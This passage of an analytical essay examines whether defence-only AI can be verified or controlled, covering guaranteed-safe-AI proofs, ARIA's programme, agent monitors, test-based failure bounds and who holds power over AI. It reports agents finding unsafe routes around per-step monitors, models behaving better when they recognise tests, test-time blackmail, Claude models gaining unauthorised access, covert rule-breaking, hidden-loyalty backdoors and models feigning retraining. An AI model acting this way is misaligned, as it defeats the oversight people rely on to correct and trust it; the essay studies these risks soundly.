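*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for getting beyond judgements. They argue that developers of dangerous AI should have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do, and that experiments alone can't show this. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

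Their plan needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect everything else. A defence AI's world model would have to predict where the debris of an intercepted missile will fall and how the neighbour's officers will react to a launch. Without a world model, a designer can prove claims about the AI's outputs, such as "it never transmits the launch code", but not about their effects, such as "nobody across the border dies".

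The plan also needs a specification of which effects are acceptable. This will often be a limit on risk, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance per year that the AI kills a bystander. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose such limits by collective deliberation.

Finally, a verifier has to produce a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people must be able to check it. The certificate might be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that bound that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

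The verifier can check each plan the AI proposes without understanding how the AI reached it, and a simple gatekeeper program can refuse every plan that lacks a valid certificate. This could work even if nobody can interpret the AI's weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would give if they worked. At level 2, an AI that nobody can inspect interprets a rule in ordinary language, which is roughly what happens when a developer trains a model to follow a written rule. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express, such as "never fire while the alarm is off". At level 7, the specification covers everything people might want in every context, and a proof of benevolence would need something close to that.

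World models are hardest to build where people are involved. Engineers already write good ones by hand for aircraft controllers, but nobody has an accurate mathematical model of how a general makes decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without giving probabilities, and requiring the AI's plan to be safe in every case. This works well for a pedestrian, who can move only so fast, but badly for a nuclear-armed neighbour. If the list includes an unprovoked launch of the neighbour's whole arsenal, no plan is safe, including doing nothing. If the designer leaves that out, her proof depends on her judgement that the neighbour won't do it.

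A world model can also be slightly wrong. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 1,000, this guaranteed probability is 99 per cent for ten steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. A proof therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for an interceptor's short flight than for an AGI that stays on guard for years.

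Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety plan relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can inspect them. This is a good reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model may be encoded in its weights in a form people can't inspect. A safety proof also needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

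### A proof is about a description

A proof about what a program can do may contain no mistake and still fail in practice, because real transistors differ from the ideal ones it describes. Suppose somebody has proved, from a computer's circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program can't change a certain memory cell. Memory cells are packed closely together, so the program can still rapidly change the cells on either side until the electrical disturbance alters that one. This is called a rowhammer attack, and in 2015 researchers at Google used one to let an ordinary program take control of a whole computer.

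The example comes from *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It sharpens Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof depends on assumptions about physics. Unlike an aircraft, a superintelligence that wanted to get round its restrictions might look for such gaps between the description and the machine. Engineers can add each new effect they discover to the description, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope that some world models will eventually rest on the laws of physics. This would leave fewer gaps, but nobody could be sure that none remained.

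Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand a proof. They think a proof is probably impossible even in principle and wouldn't be worth pursuing even if it were possible, and that society should take justified risks. They argue for stopping because they think developers grow AIs whose drives are only loosely related to what the operators intended, and that a superintelligence made this way with today's knowledge would predictably kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, rather than a car with faulty seat belts. Showing that proof is an unreasonable standard therefore doesn't answer them. A critic would need evidence that training instils the intended drives well enough.

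### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put the plan into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme backed by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research. ARIA has committed £59 million to it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. He hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

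The programme had set aside £18 million for machine-learning specialists to train AI to use its tools. ARIA cancelled the competition for it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the skills the specialists were meant to develop, so he moved the effort into the tools themselves.

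The other reason for the change was political. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA adds that events disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, though existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, could run to their scheduled end.

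The programme now funds an open-source toolkit for large numbers of AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs, while people audit the specifications and assumptions. Until July 2026, it also invited bids from teams to build and verify critical software components and from teams to attack them. It is due to end in late 2027.

The technical work on proofs became easier than its planners had expected, but the hope that everyone would put powerful AI behind a verified gate faded. Ammann also points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it, and that outsiders need good reason to believe it applies to the system in question. A rival would doubt this if it suspected that there was a second, altered copy of a defence AI. Ammann is also uncertain how much AI agents can help people write proofs, since this still depends on how aligned and reliable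 the agents are.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The clearest sign of progress came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers from the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build into their software. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying the core of seL4, a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

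These libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a component huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically turned the tests into specifications, according to OpenNET, a Russian technology news site. Claude then had to prove that no input smaller than 64 megabytes could cause a crash. Testing could never cover all such inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and rule out memory errors and failed internal checks as well as crashes.

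The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them, because a much smaller program, a proof checker, confirms every step. People have to trust only the checker, the specifications and the model of the computer. The checking also reduces the need to trust Claude, since a false step would fail whatever Claude's motives. During this work, Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, let certain inputs overflow the memory reserved for them.

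The main property is modest, since an image library that garbled every picture without crashing would satisfy it. Claude did prove more about one component, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its format. The proofs also assume a simplified environment, a single-threaded program on a RISC-V chip, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips with a different supporting library.

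Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder verification is on x86, the common case. The routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions on the simpler system and 316 on the x86 system. Leip's team still proved a security property for a complete x86 program. Their assumptions include a particular model of processor, an operating system that grants requests for memory, and no outside interference. A rowhammer attack by another program would violate the last assumption.

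As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, discussing an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude express some of the company's code in formal mathematics and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't establish that the remaining code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the garbled pictures suggest they are right.

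For a defence-only AI, this work makes it realistic to verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks the alarm and locks the launcher. It doesn't cover the model's weights, which would determine what the AI judges to be an attack.

### Checking what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as sending messages, running programs and moving money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce limits on such agents, and found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task.

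The first problem is translating the rule from ordinary language into a formal specification, which people increasingly ask a language model to do. Models usually get the grammar right, but on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier could then correctly prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended.

Monitoring an agent while it works is the most mature method. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But a monitor usually judges one step at a time, so agents can get around it. In a study of agents that handled customers' transactions, the monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly.

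Part of the danger comes from repeated attempts. If a monitor independently stops each unsafe action with probability 0.94, and a persistent agent tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71 per cent. A defence AI forbidden to launch missiles might try to switch off a rival's radar, then its power supply, then its commanders' telephones. A monitor that detects only missile launches would let all of these through.

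These figures could change a great deal. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest possible rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. The result about blocked actions depends on a single study. Still, it fits human behaviour, since people also look for another way to reach a target when a rule blocks them.

### Counting failures

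Where nobody can prove that an AI will never fail, a designer may still try to show that it fails very rarely. A system that judged 32 radar tracks a second would make about a billion decisions in a year. If it failed once in a million decisions, that would mean about 1,000 failures a year on average. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through the year without any failure, it would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion. Many failures would be harmless, and people might catch others in time, but a single failure that they missed could start a war.

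Tests can't easily establish such low rates. Suppose an AI goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the AI gets through a thousand simulated crises without a wrong shot, a tester can therefore claim only that it fires wrongly in fewer than 0.3 per cent of crises. To claim a rate below one in a million, she would need three million crises without an error, and for one in 100 billion, 300 billion.

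Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of the same clean record, so the evidence supports little more than "probably". They also warn that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a rival may change its tactics once it learns how a defence AI reacts.

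Real trials are rarely independent. A tester may learn little more from a thousand versions of one border crisis, with the names and dates changed, than from a dozen. A second AI that checks the first may help less than its own failure rate suggests, because two models trained on much the same text probably fail in some of the same cases.

A failure rate gives less assurance against an enemy, because it is an average over a range of situations and an enemy can choose the situation. If an AI misbehaves only when it hears a secret phrase, testing it in three million ordinary crises won't expose the flaw, but anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

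### An AI that recognises a test

The bound of 3/n assumes that the AI behaves in a test as it would in a real crisis. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 100 of the 1,000 simulated crises show what it does when it believes a crisis is real, so the upper bound rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean record supports no bound.

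Testers don't know what share of tests the AI recognises. They can look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but an AI may notice a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test can change its behaviour greatly. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more than eight times as often in runs where it said the situation was real as in runs where it said it was a test. More realistic tests would help, and for everyday work a developer can copy real cases almost exactly. It is much harder to fake a war convincingly for a system that reads the news, monitors radar and may be cleverer than the scenario's authors.

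### What is known about trained systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example of a judgement based on tests. Among other things, it covers the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in the company's own models, which Anthropic rated "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's previous report had rated this risk "very low". The commentary also notes that one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months.

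One of Anthropic's central claims is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone is meant to show only that such a misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that hid its aims whenever it recognised a test could defeat at least two of these arguments at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

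METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

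The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto it, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

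For a defence-only AI, the reason METR gave matters more than the rating. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, and people want a defence AI because it would be capable.

Models have also misbehaved in ways nobody planned. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents recognised that an attack was out of bounds and carried on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them connected. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

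These cases reverse the usual worry about tests, since the models had been told that a real situation was an exercise. The same could happen to a defence AI during a drill. The cases reflect badly on the testers as well as the models, but they don't show that Claude would attack a system it believed to be real and off limits.

Anthropic's search for other cases also shows how hard it is to turn incidents into a rate. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because many of the recorded runs gave the model no way to reach a real system and so provide little evidence of what it does when it can. The result also depends partly on Claude's ability and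 willingness to recognise misconduct by other copies of Claude.

Training improves behaviour, as it did when Anthropic's newer models stopped resorting to blackmail in tests. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained two older OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. They then tried the models on 26 kinds of test unlike the training examples. One model, o3, secretly broke rules or withheld information in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

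A thirtyfold improvement that carries over to unfamiliar situations is good evidence that developers can instil limits by training. It is still far from a guarantee, since 0.4 per cent means about four covert actions in every 1,000 opportunities. Part of the improvement may also come from the models recognising that they were being tested. They remarked on this more often after training, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer.

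Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has the same doubt about the results that companies publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A defence-only AI might be on duty for decades, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

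## Does the developer's design decide who controls the system?

Even if a developer trains an AI that uses force only against attackers, other people can still buy, seize or steal it. Whether the rule then stays in place depends on how the developer built it in and what the new holder can do.

### Four powers

Control of an AI consists of the powers to instruct it, retrain it, run it and switch it off, and different people can hold these powers.

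The power to retrain an AI matters most in the long run, because whoever has it can change whose instructions the AI obeys. Retraining requires the weights and enough suitable chips, so someone who runs a copy on their own computers can often retrain it too. Someone who wants to switch the AI off can shut down only the copies they can find.

Rampart is a hypothetical AI designed to act only in defence. Its developer has trained it never to attack first and has left some dangerous skills out of its training. Ordinary software keeps its missile launchers locked unless an attack alarm is on. The developer encrypts the weights, monitors how customers use Rampart, and can switch it off remotely. The table shows what happens to each safeguard under four possible holders of Rampart.

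| Design choice | Developer | Customer using the developer's computers | Government that seizes the company | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained rule** | Lasts until the developer retrains Rampart | Lasts, unless the customer tricks Rampart | Lasts until the government retrains Rampart | Lasts until the thief retrains Rampart |
| **Missing skills** | Slow to add | Last | Slow to add | Slow to add |
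| **Launcher lock** | The developer can change it | Lasts | The government can change it | Gone, but the thief has no launchers |
| **Encryption** | The developer has the keys | Lasts | The government can demand the keys | Lasts only if the thief lacks the keys |
| **Monitoring and off switch** | The developer has them | The developer has them | The government has them | Gone |

A developer is an organisation, so it can require several people to agree before anyone changes the weights. This stops an employee from changing them alone, but it stops the chief executive only if he can't dismiss the others whose agreement is required.

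The customer's arrangement is the safest for the neighbours, but a government would dislike it because a company in another country could switch off the government's defences during a war. The government would probably ask for a copy of Rampart on its own computers. If it could get at the unencrypted weights, it could then retrain that copy, even if the contract forbade it.

A government that seizes the company gets nearly everything, including the legal power to pressure the staff. It still needs people who know how to retrain the model, and they may refuse, resign or tell a newspaper.

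A thief could carry away a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, on a one-terabyte drive. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, sending the file over the network takes more than eleven days, which gives someone a chance to notice. After a successful theft, the developer still has its own copy but can't switch off the thief's.

Leaving a skill out of an AI's training is a more lasting safeguard than training the AI to refuse, if someone else takes control of it. An AI that refuses to design a virus may still know how, so the new holder only has to remove the refusal. If the AI never learned, the new holder has to find the data and teach it. This safeguard is limited for a defence AI, which has to know a lot about attacks to recognise them.

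### The developer decides

Bach, Berleant and Potapov write in *AIShield* that an AGI is "ultimately a tool" that will try to do "the bidding of its creator". They wrote the text for the Lifeboat Foundation, which works on threats to human survival. They suggest that if Plato had built an AGI, he would have told it to create the perfect Platonic society, and that a well-designed AGI would have kept that society going for ever.

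The view that the developer's choices decide who controls the AI depends on the assumptions that training gives the AI the loyalties the developer chose, that those loyalties last, and that nobody else gets the weights.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe what a developer or head of government could do if these assumptions held. A coup can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part, but AI that did their jobs would remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI that openly obeyed him, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup.

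Someone could also give an AI a hidden loyalty. For example, a few employees could add training examples that teach Rampart to behave normally until it receives a signal, and to obey the chief executive from then on. The army could test Rampart, find nothing wrong and install it. If Rampart later helped to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. The defence-only rule would give little protection if the chief executive attempted a coup, because Rampart could treat the people resisting it as attackers.

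Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. An army could also buy from several developers. If each developer's AI independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its AI is compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance that most of it is compromised falls to about 0.7 per cent, but the chance that at least a third is compromised rises to about 14 per cent. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a third might be enough for a coup.

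A comment in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raises a good objection to the idea that a leader who uses AI to seize power would be in control. The leader would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then very easily take power for itself. The more the AI can do without human help, the more the plan depends on the AI actually being loyal.

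### Nobody controls it

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it and whatever the builder wants. They argue that the developer can't choose its drives, and that the superintelligence could stop people from correcting them.

The idea that the builder's intentions hardly matter is old. The Singularity Institute's early plan for Friendly AI, known as collective volition, was to have an AI work out what humanity as a whole would want. The plan included advice against political fights over the design. Hibbard took the reasoning to be that designers with good intentions were as likely to produce an unfriendly AI as designers with evil ones. He objected that if the Institute decided not to create a superintelligence, other groups, some with far more money, could still build one.

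*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if a developer released an AGI, or somebody leaked it, it could earn money, rent computers and run more copies of itself, and people would be unable to turn it off. If the authorities deleted 99 per cent of a thousand copies, the remaining ten would become more than a thousand again after seven doublings. The article accepts that people could in principle build AGI and stay in charge, but only through an international effort very different from the present race.

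The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that poorly chosen drives make an AI uncontrollable only if it is also too capable for people to stop. Operators can switch off and retrain an AI whose drives are slightly wrong, as developers do now. Training also instils some limits, though not reliably. A critic can therefore accept Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about drives and still expect people to control an AGI of roughly human ability, at least while there are few copies of it. The reply is much weaker for a superintelligence, because people might not be able to correct it after a first mistake.

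### Whoever holds it decides

Hibbard expected the US government to take over any project that succeeded, and to threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited as a precedent the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government feared losing its ability to read other countries' codes.

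The precedent is weaker than Hibbard suggests. The government put a secrecy order on Davida's invention but did not take over his research, and after protests it withdrew the order within months. Hibbard adds that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research. But an encryption device can't disable another country's missiles, so a government would have a stronger reason to keep control of an AGI. The US government's disputes with AI developers in 2026 are a more recent test of Hibbard's prediction.

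Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's rules. Developers put safeguards into a model through training, and further training can remove them, as AI Frontiers explains. Users produced "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release, and for Llama 2 this cost about $200 in server fees. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training, but others have often found ways round them.

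Different parties may control the chips, the weights and legal force. Suppose a developer in one country runs Rampart on rented computers in another, with the weights encrypted. The second country's police can switch it off by cutting the power, but they can't instruct it or retrain it. The developer's own government can order the company to do both, but the company can comply only while the foreign computers are running. A thief who has the weights but no chips can't run the system.

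Llama's users were changing models that could not resist. A much more capable AI might recognise that a new holder was retraining it and pretend to have changed. The holder would then believe he controlled it until it refused an order. Possession therefore seems likely to decide who controls today's systems and somewhat more capable ones, but less likely to decide who controls a superintelligence.

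### Design binds every holder

Some people hope that a developer can train an AI to refuse certain orders from anyone, including the developer. For this to work, training has to instil the refusal, the AI has to recognise forbidden orders, and it has to be impossible for anyone to retrain it secretly.

The January 2026 version of *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that people at Anthropic are training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not lie, commit sabotage, or resist retraining or shutdown.

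The constitution limits the power to instruct Claude but not the powers to retrain it or switch it off. Anthropic has a good reason for this. If training has given Claude bad values by mistake, people need to be able to correct them, and an AI that resisted retraining by a thief might also resist retraining by its developer.

A defence AI with this design would be less useful to a thief, who would have to retrain it before it would fire at anyone. But an enemy could fake evidence that somebody had stolen the weights, and the AI might then stop defending its owner during an attack.

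OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from the people who use those products. Businesses and users can change a lot about how the model behaves, but only within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals for the company: to deploy models step by step so that they empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage.

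In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", so it has chosen not to build a benevolent AI in the full sense. This makes the AI's behaviour easier to predict, but how much good the AI does depends more on the people at the top of the chain of command.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another limit in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws even when their owners order them to, unlike "AI henchmen", which obey their owners regardless of the law. One advantage is that the rules already exist, and legislatures and courts can change them in public. A law-following AI in an army would refuse to help its commander overthrow an elected government.

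If a government seized the AI, this would restrain that government only if the law did too. A dictator can make repression legal and then order a law-following AI to carry it out. The law is also least settled where a defence AI would most need it, as the disagreement over the strikes on Iran showed.

Another problem is that the developer can rewrite all these documents. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't set out who is in charge of changes to the constitution or who has to approve them. He also thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct it. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that the constitution can't yet bind Anthropic as a national constitution binds a government. A more basic question, raised in a Lawfare article, is where the power to give such a document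 constitutional authority comes from.

The constitution also applies only to Claude models for general use. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, and a model for military defence might well be one of them.

A rule that its author can change still makes misuse slower and harder to hide. A chief executive who wanted Claude's help with a coup would have to order retraining first, and the people who carried out the order would know about it. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work of training AI, because fewer people will be able to notice such an order.

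### Customers decide

Even if a company built an AGI that served only the company, a competitor could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and customers would buy that one. Competition would then give many people the power to instruct AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman similarly write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

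The argument holds only if several sellers offer AI of similar ability and customers can tell what they are buying. It would fail if an AI had a hidden loyalty, or if one developer's AI became far more capable than the rest.

It is also a poor argument for defence-only AI. The customers would mostly be governments, and some would prefer an AI that could also strike first. Their neighbours would suffer from that choice but would not be customers, so a developer that sold only Rampart could lose these governments to a less scrupulous rival.

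Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, and people will have less power to make them care. No AI has to rebel for this to happen. If companies that leave decisions to AI grow 10 per cent a year faster than the others, their relative size will double in just over seven years, even if everyone would have preferred to keep people in charge.

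At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Altman described a similar future in which people would come to rely on AI they couldn't really understand, and society could go off in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025). Some people think this has already begun. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) complains that AI companies claim only the government can slow them down, while the government claims the market will set the pace, and that both say they can't stop because of the race with China.

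Gradual disempowerment is plausible but not inevitable. Voters can require a person to approve certain decisions, as they already require doctors and pilots to hold licences. But a country with such a rule might fall behind one without it. The pressure to drop the rule is greatest in defence, because a country that waits for a person's approval may lose to an enemy that doesn't wait.

### Which of these views can be true together?

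| View | When it is most plausible |
|---|---|
| **The developer decides** | For today's AI while the developer keeps the weights, and for AGI if training can instil lasting loyalties |
| **Nobody controls it** | For superintelligence, and for AGI that has spread to many computers |
| **Whoever holds it decides** | For today's AI, and for AGI that can't resist retraining |
| **Design binds every holder** | For today's AI, mainly as a way to delay misuse and expose it; for superintelligence, only if its values are right |
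| **Customers decide** | For any AI short of superintelligence that several developers can match |

Most of these views are compatible when applied to today's AI. A developer chooses how its model behaves by default, competition influences that choice, and someone who steals the weights can undo it.

The views conflict more about AGI. A developer can't be sure of keeping control if a government can seize the system and retrain it. A design can't constrain a government that has plenty of time and willing engineers, but it may work long enough to prevent a sudden coup from succeeding. If AGI were as easy to copy as Llama, the developer's design would matter much less than who else had a copy and what they wanted.

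A superintelligence might be designed so that nobody, including its developer, could make it do harm, retrain it or switch it off. People would then have a benevolent AI that they could not control.

### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever accept that outcome. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked the idea in an October lecture at Harvard. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He was referring to a consensus in the industry that AI will replace people as the main force in society, which he said exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

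Ball argued that people who believed in the consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to put far more people out of work than it has. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, especially if AI-run companies began to outcompete those run by people. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard the resignation that Ball had in mind from an employee of a large AI developer. He expected a superintelligence to rule over everyone and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regarded this as one of the better outcomes (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

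On 22 November, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman had said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to tell people that AI would cure cancer but that they would lose "all agency and control and voice in the future".

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that both men were reacting to a view common at Anthropic, though neither named the company. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees expect people to safely give up authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases they should. They reason that once an AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters make the same argument about self-driving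 cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The comparison has a weakness. People can count a car's crashes over millions of journeys and take a bad model off the road. They would have no such record for an AI that governs, and might not be able to remove it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thought it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern, but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

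He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. He had told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed "for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Axios stood by its original report.

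These remarks are consistent with his reply if turning a case over to AI means letting it complete a task under laws that people make. But that distinction is hard to apply to defence, because an AI that concludes an attack has begun and returns fire is completing a task and may also be taking its country into a war.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. Both of their companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision. Amodei also thinks people may want to limit how far AI builds its own successors, but he didn't specify a limit, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

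In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They added that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They therefore accept that a good design might not keep people in charge.

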